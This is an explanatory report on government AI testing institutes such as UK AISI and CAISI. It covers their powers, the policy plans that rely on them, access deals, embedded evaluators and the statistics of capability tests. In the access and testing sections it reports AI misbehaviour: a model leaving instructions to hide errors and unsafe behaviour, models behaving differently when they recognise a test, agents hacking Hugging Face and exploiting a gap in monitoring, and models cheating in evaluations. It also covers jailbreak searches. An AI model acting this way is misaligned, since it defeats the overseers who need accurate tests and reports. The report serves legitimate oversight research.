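# Government testing of AI models as common ground between rival plans for AI

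## What state testing institutes are, and which plans call for them

A state testing institute is a government body with its own technical staff that tests AI models. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both date from November 2023. They work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They try to examine a model before its developer (the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) releases it.

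State testing institutes have support from people who agree on little else. Their supporters include campaigners for a law against more powerful AI, American officials whose first concern is to stay ahead of China, and legislators and academics who see AI as one more technology for the economy to absorb. These groups would draw opposite conclusions from much of what a tester might find. They all want government testers in large part because they have different work in mind for them.

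### What the institutes do

Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, lists three functions for the British body: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and exchanging information. In an evaluation, a developer opens a model to the institute, often before release. Staff then set the model tasks, or try to get round its protections, and report what they find to the developer and to other parts of government. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre.)

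UK AISI and CAISI measure, advise and help to write voluntary standards, but unlike a regulator, they cannot order a developer to change anything. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* offers cars as a comparison. The US road safety agency crashes vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. Speaking about CAISI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people want to know, "Has someone checked out this model?", but that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

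Developers also test their own models. An in-house team knows a model better than any outsider, but it answers to the people who want to sell it. The British government cited this conflict of interest when it argued for a public body in 2023, promising in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework".

Private auditors remove some of that conflict of interest but introduce another, because the developer decides whether to let them in. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. A state institute's legal position is hardly better, but it has a public budget and connections to the rest of the state. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from several agencies to take part in testing in classified environments, and UK AISI works with the defence ministry's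 science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. A private firm can hire equally good chemists, but it cannot ordinarily ask an intelligence agency which step a hostile weapons programme is stuck on.

### Why 2023, and what the institutes may do in law

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its abilities surprised governments that had no technical staff to assess them. A year later, British ministers called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They expected more powerful models in 2024, with abilities that perhaps nobody would fully understand, and the new institute's first task was to have tests ready for those models.

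According to the OECD, the British body grew out of a taskforce that had operated since April 2023. The government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. That same month, NIST set up a US AI Safety Institute on President Biden's instructions, and Japan later followed. Burges Salmon's *AI Safety Institutes*, a law firm's summary of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that all three are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They probably lack those powers because ministers wanted to know what the models could do before deciding what, if anything, to forbid.

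Both institutes have since changed their names and some of what they cover. The British institute was founded to cover subjects ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity's loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech and will concentrate on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

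The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as "more or less the same". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Following the order, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its assessments from earlier in 2026 carry the name CAISI.

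Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and CAISI's remit mentions only voluntary agreements. *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, until President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office. Even that order required companies to share only data about their models, not access to the models themselves.

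British law may change first. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko has sought amendments to the same bill on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

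An institute without powers can still matter if powerful people read its findings. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from UK AISI. The letter said of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. At the same appearance, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI that would include checks by independent experts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute was more guarded than the headlines. It believed that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, but remained "highly uncertain".

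### The plans

Halt plans would stop or cap the development of more capable AI by law or treaty. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted a British example, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill defines a superintelligence by its capability to displace or circumvent human authorities. Somebody therefore has to establish whether a given system has that capability. A supporter of prohibition suggests UK AISI as the "regulator of choice" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

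The first aim of a race plan is to keep one country or alliance ahead in AI. The clearest official text is the Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), and CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, but his administration has kept the testers. The reason is in their remit, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out and which includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors in the adversaries' systems.

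Supporters of a diffusion plan see AI as an ordinary technology that should spread widely, and they want to deal with harm where people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they favour resilience against misuse over controls on who may build models. In the Associated Press report, Kapoor complains that no standard process exists for checking how safely AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without human prompting) act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly argues that the UK must spread AI through its economy, and that this will not happen if people do not trust the technology. The committee identifies the lack of statutory powers for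 model access as a gap in British law. It also discusses a "power to stop", which is harder to reconcile with treating AI as an ordinary technology.

Scientists' roadmaps are statements or papers in which many researchers jointly set out how governments should manage AI risk. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for public institutions with enough technical expertise to oversee frontier models, and for rules that tighten when models reach set levels of ability. Bengio also led the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which gathers evidence and leaves policy to governments. In a February 2025 statement (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), British ministers cited the report and promised that UK AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

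Developers have their own plans. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, describe how each company will test its models and what protections it will add as they become more capable. Both companies also support outside testing. OpenAI has asked American policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, and the two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also promote private evaluation firms. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits.

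### The vocabulary of testing

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its developer allows. In UK AISI's cyber tests, for example, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that can require ten years' experience in a person. These figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A model that refuses a task scores nothing, however able it is, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the protections reduced or removed. Testers also use tools, prompting and sometimes further training to get a model to show its full ability, a process they call elicitation.

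In a safeguard test, the testers play the attacker to see whether a model's protections against misuse hold up. UK AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes. That time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, but the staff still found a way past the protections of every system they tested. A model's abilities can therefore become more dangerous while the model becomes harder to misuse, and a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide both changes.

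A threshold is the test result at which a stated consequence follows. If a law required developers to notify ministers as soon as a model completed any expert-level cyber task, the threshold would be one completed task. By UK AISI's figures, a model reached that threshold in 2025. Under US Executive Order 14409, a model whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The word also has a looser use. ControlAI proposes licences for models above certain "compute thresholds", which are levels of computing power that an official can check without testing what the model can do.

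A release gate is a rule that forbids a developer from releasing a model until an authority is satisfied with the model's test results. Most countries regulate medicines this way, with manufacturers running trials and getting approval before they can sell a drug. ControlAI's licensing scheme would also add earlier gates, where a developer would have to meet safety requirements before continuing its work. A threshold does not have to lead to a gate. In the cyber task example, the developer would send a notice and could release the model the same afternoon. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the power to delay a release.

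### Five jobs for one kind of test

The expert-level cyber task of 2025 shows how a single test result can serve several purposes. A supporter of a halt would see it as evidence of an ability that the law should cap. A defence official would see it as a warning of what a rival's model may soon do, and a hospital manager as a reason to repair the network before buying anything new. These uses require different people to trust the testers. A hospital has to trust its own government's testers, whereas a treaty would require China to trust American testers, or both countries to trust someone else's. The table matches each job with the plans that depend on it most, though several plans include more than one.

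| Job | Which plans assign it | Who uses the result | Who must believe it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a halt | Halt plans | Governments that have agreed to the halt | Rival governments | The developer must stop, or other governments treat the agreement as broken |
| Deciding on releases | Scientists' roadmaps; halt plans that include licensing | The authority that holds the release gate | The developer, and a court if the developer appeals | The model stays unreleased until the developer fixes the fault |
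| Assessing threats and rival countries' models | Race plans | Defence, intelligence and cyber agencies | The institute's own government and its allies | Agencies strengthen defences or warn against a foreign model |
| Measuring AI in use | Diffusion plans | Businesses, public services and the regulators of each sector | Buyers and users of AI | Users change how they work with the model, which stays on sale |
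| Informing the public | Scientists' roadmaps and diffusion plans, with support from developers | Voters, legislators and journalists | People who may distrust both companies and government | Pressure for new laws, or slower uptake of AI |

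## Getting access to models, and why developers offer it

Testers need access to a model before they can start any of the five jobs. Some developers publish their models' weights (the file of numbers that training produces), which anyone, including an institute, can download. But developers keep most frontier models on their own servers, so an institute without legal powers has to ask for access, and how much it can find out depends on the terms it gets.

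### What a tester can ask for

The simplest arrangement is remote use, in which the developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers and gives the testers an account, much as it would a paying customer. The developer can log every question and close the account at any time. Testers who hold a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and study its internal workings without asking permission, but they need expensive hardware and security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the copy. Remote use is enough for most capability evaluations. Holding the weights is worth the added expense and security when the testers need to alter the model or when their questions are secret.

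An evaluator's questions can reveal secrets. If an evaluator keeps asking about one step in making a weapon, anyone who reads the log learns which step the government is worried about. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, which avoids this problem if the model runs inside the classified system. But unless some of the developer's staff hold security clearances, the developer may learn that its model is dangerous without learning why.

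Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, and they also need the customer version to test the safeguards. NIST says that CAISI often receives versions with "reduced or removed" safeguards. If the safeguards are only reduced and the model fails a task, testers cannot be sure whether it lacked the ability or a remaining safeguard got in the way.

Finished answers can also mislead. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning trace from customers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An outsider would probably need training records to find something like that. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research,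 an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, found that models may act differently when they recognise a test. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning trace if the developer lets them see it.

When evaluators get access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for a long time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose too early in development for any final test to have caught it. Apollo was trying to win early access for itself when it made this argument, but its point about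 timing still seems right. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements provides for evaluation before release but sets no minimum number of days.

Finally, the parties have to settle who controls the findings. A developer may keep the right to veto publication, the right to remove confidential passages, or no control at all. In announcing CAISI's agreements, NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose but did not commit to publishing anything. Government evaluators give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

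### What the institutes' agreements provide

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test new models before release. UK AISI has relied on voluntary access ever since. It can ask for a version without safeguards or for two more weeks of testing, but the developer can refuse. Companies that want to cooperate can also face pressure to refuse, as with the White House request to withhold models from UK AISI.

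In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested one new model from each company before its release.

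The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of companies to five. These agreements and the renegotiated versions of the older two are more explicitly about national security than the original two were. One purpose NIST lists is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Supporters of a race plan would give that reason for testing more readily than safety campaigners would.

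CAISI's more than 40 evaluations work out at about two a month since the first agreements. NIST counts tests before and after release together, so the total does not show how often CAISI saw a model in time to affect its launch. It also does not show how thorough the tests were. The Associated Press puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. If CAISI did nothing but evaluate models at that rate, it would have roughly $400,000 for each evaluation.

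### Embedded evaluators

The deepest access developers have publicly described goes to private organisations, not governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

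The evaluators are the first step of Amodei's three-step plan to slow the improvement of AI models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei puts the evaluators first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared.

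On 15 October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six of them received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds some details of how its models are built because the same evaluators may also work for other companies. Only METR has this level of access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. In the lowest, an evaluator such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is therefore useful to know the evaluator's tier when an Anthropic model is described as "independently evaluated".

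OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when it let in one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, though the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

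In September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment. They include access in proportion to the task, within legal and security limits (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*), and time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and the systems that monitor its models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

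The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal, even where the same company is the host.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary of a 61-page report, without the right to reveal OpenAI's redactions on their own | The Straits Times |
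| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no fixed end | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and some design details | Their own reports without prior approval, and their objections to any redactions | UA.News |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions of chosen models, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Their own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence they print | UA.News |

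OpenAI has given a great deal of access by any earlier standard. The summer trial involved about six weeks of one person's work, while Apollo's project involves two years' worth. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the deal.

However, OpenAI has not given outsiders the same access as an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).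 Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but judges that it falls short of the pledge. That assessment seems fair. The restriction on conversation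 matters most, because an outsider often learns where to look from an employee who is worried about something.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. The state institutes still have their classified knowledge, and the developer does not choose them. But the private teams have shown that a developer can open its training records to outsiders when it wants to, so an institute that sees only a finished model could reasonably ask to see more.

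### What developers want from it

Both of the leading developers now ask governments for more than voluntary testing. In early 2025 Anthropic wanted governments to help measure security risks and to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. By June 2026, Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's account of the essay, a government agency would have the power to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would also require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on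 AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

OpenAI had already asked for more support for CAISI, and on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Altman later suggested to the UN Security Council that industry and governments develop a safety standard together.

The strongest reason for developers to give a government access to their models is that it has secret expertise they cannot buy elsewhere. This explains why they want government help in testing for risks from weapons and cyber-attacks. The reason applies less to loss of control, where intelligence agencies have no such expertise and developers have turned to groups such as METR and Apollo.

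Convenience is another possible motive. NIST calls CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, and a company facing separate laws in California, New York and Illinois might prefer to deal with one office in Washington. But CAISI's role does not override state law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 even though the company had cooperated with CAISI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers may instead hope that a competent federal tester will make it easier for Congress to replace state rules with national ones. OpenAI's support for both national rules and CAISI fits this explanation, but Anthropic's record fits it less well, since the company backed transparency bills in all three states.

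Developers also need people to believe them. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) picks this out as the essay's most telling line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some evidence would help attackers or competitors if published, so outsiders should read it privately and report their conclusions. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares, and investors would presumably pay more for a company that outsiders had examined. They would also notice a bad report, so a company has reason to care who controls publication.

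The last motive is competition. A developer that delays a model to fix a fault may lose customers to one that does not, so a careful company benefits if every developer has the same duties. Amodei asks governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial position and the United States' lead. The events after his essay are probably the best evidence for his case. Public pressure was enough to get a matching pledge from OpenAI within a day, but two months later OpenAI's actual terms were weaker than Anthropic's, and no rule required it to do better.

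### The bargain, and what critics make of it

Critics of voluntary access object that developers can withdraw it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that independent checks grow weaker when companies police their own models and the government's role is unsettled. On this reading, a minister can deflect voters' demands for a law by answering that experts are already looking at the models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei's plan, that Anthropic has committed itself only to being watched, not to slowing down.

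Other critics suspect that the leading developers want regulation because it will burden smaller rivals. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead as he does now that Anthropic leads. That is a decent answer to the charge of opportunism, but an expensive test could still favour large companies even if the person who proposed it meant well.

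Developers can answer the first group of critics by pointing to their own calls for binding law, but those calls are weak evidence while Washington is unlikely to act on them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the proposed slowdown soon after Amodei's essay. A company risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes. The terms it grants today are better evidence, so Anthropic's surrender of its veto over METR's reports counts for more than either company's statements. State institutes could also ask for the right Apollo has to describe publicly the limits on its work, which would make it harder for a developer to reduce access quietly.

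But no developer has given a voluntary tester the power to stop a release, and a rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a new model will earn $50 million a week, and that a test costs the developer $2 million in staff time and computing. The developer values the institute's findings, and the reputation for openness that comes with them, at $10 million, so it expects to gain $8 million by letting the testers in. Now suppose that the institute can hold back a model, and does so one time in five, for five weeks on average. The expected cost of delay is one-fifth of $250 million, or $50 million. The developer would now expect to lose $42 million by cooperating, so it will refuse if it is free to.

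A voluntary testing institute gives up the power to block anything or otherwise act on its findings, and in return developers let it see models it could not otherwise reach. This trade was sensible in 2023, when governments had no law to enforce, but it becomes harder to maintain as governments attach consequences to the results. Executive Order 14409, with its classified cyber threshold, already gives developers more reason to care what a test finds.

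A legal duty changes a developer's incentives, because it can no longer avoid the delay by refusing the test. If its competitors have the same duty, it also has less reason to fear losing customers while it waits. So Amodei can consistently offer voluntary access now and ask for a government power to block models later. For the same reason, a government can infer little from how developers have welcomed CAISI and UK AISI about how they would treat a tester that could block their models.

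## Running a test and stating how sure the result is

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to turn a general worry, such as criminals using AI to break into company networks, into a measurement that others can rely on. The procedure is much the same for all five jobs. Testers choose a harm, design tasks that stand in for it, and measure how well people do on those tasks. They then set the model up to perform as well as it can, run it many times and score the runs. Finally, they estimate how much of the result could be luck, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

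A choice at any of these steps can change the result. UK AISI has published enough about one of its cyber tests, "The Last Ones", to show how.

### Designing and running "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's simpler cyber tests ask a model to exploit a weakness in a computer system and find a piece of text hidden there. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to get through many machines in sequence. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. The attacker tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group these steps and let testers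 give partial credit. Partial credit is useful because a model that fails at step 31 is much closer to being dangerous than one that fails at step 2, though neither has completed the attack.

Evaluators can interpret a model's score by comparing it with a human baseline. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", so a model that finishes it has done several days of skilled work. For other tests, the baseline is the experts' average score. Biologists with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% on one of the institute's question sets, so a score of 50%, which sounds mediocre, would put a model well ahead of them. Baselines can also be wrong, since some rest on estimates. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

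The next step is elicitation. A language model can only produce text, so testers put it inside a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. For "The Last Ones" they used a standard scaffold with a collection of common hacking tools. They also gave each run a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes and might have told ministers that the attack was beyond any current model.

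Good elicitation takes skilled work as well as computing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model. The model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. Testers should do this tuning on practice tasks and keep the final tasks separate. Otherwise they may build a scaffold that suits the final tasks in particular and overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

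Elicitation practices also go out of date. Extra tokens rarely helped earlier models, which tended to get stuck, lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from mistakes. But since November 2025, UK AISI has found that leading models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. A test run with a token budget that was ample in 2024 may now miss much of what a model can do.

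The right budget depends on the purpose of the test, however. UK AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task (in an expert's working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. It caps this test at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Raising the cap to 50 million lengthens the best models' estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Officials need a fixed budget to measure how quickly models are improving, although the measured rate depends on which budget the testers choose. To learn what a well-funded attacker could do, they need the largest budget the institute can afford.

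Even when a test has a clear pass condition, such as reaching the database, a model can meet it by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the software running the test. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating. UK AISI's staff therefore read through the records of runs before publishing a capability result, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published scores. Reading the records can also reveal scores that are too low, for example because a bug stopped the model from finishing a task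 it could have done.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step test. It succeeded in three of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of 10.

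### What ten runs can establish

A model does not do the same thing every time, so the same version could succeed three times in one set of 10 runs and six times in the next. An apparent doubling within weeks could therefore be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in 10 runs, that range is about 7% to 65%. A model that really succeeded 7% of the time would have only about a one in 40 chance of succeeding in three or more runs out of 10, and a model that really succeeded 65% of the time would have about the same chance of succeeding in three or fewer.

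| Result | Success rate in the test | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April version of Mythos Preview) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 (invented, for comparison) | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 (invented, for comparison) | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The two real intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally able and succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, the successes would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore do not show that the newer version was better. UK AISI had other grounds for thinking it was, because the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had finished before.

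More runs would resolve the uncertainty, but they take a lot of compute. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per run, the comparison could use 8.4 billion tokens. UK AISI has since released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise enough.

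Showing that a model can do a task at all takes much less evidence than measuring how often it succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's ability. One genuine success was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack under test conditions.

Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder. If a model has a chance p of success on each run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest p that would still produce that many failures in a row one time in 20. Unless n is small, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%. Testers would need 300 failures in a row to lower this upper bound to 1%. The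 same rule applies to a harmful act that never occurs during a test, such as an agent deleting a user's files.

A low success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, testers who run it 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal group that ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one. An authority that decides on releases therefore has to choose whether it would rather risk clearing a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one.

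All of these figures describe a single task. Even 1,000 runs of "The Last Ones" would provide little evidence about a network with a different design. For a suite of tasks, UK AISI normally runs each task 10 times and calculates the model's success rate on each. It then divides the standard deviation of those rates (a measure of how widely they vary) by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. If a suite has 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 40 divided by 5, or 8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 16 points either side of the average. If the variation comes from real differences between the tasks, repeating the same 25 would hardly narrow this interval, and the testers would need more tasks.

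### Testing people in a laboratory

A cyber range can measure an attack from start to finish because the whole attack takes place on computers. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. In UK AISI's written tests, non-experts who used a leading model to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. Written tests can't show whether beginners could follow such instructions in a laboratory.

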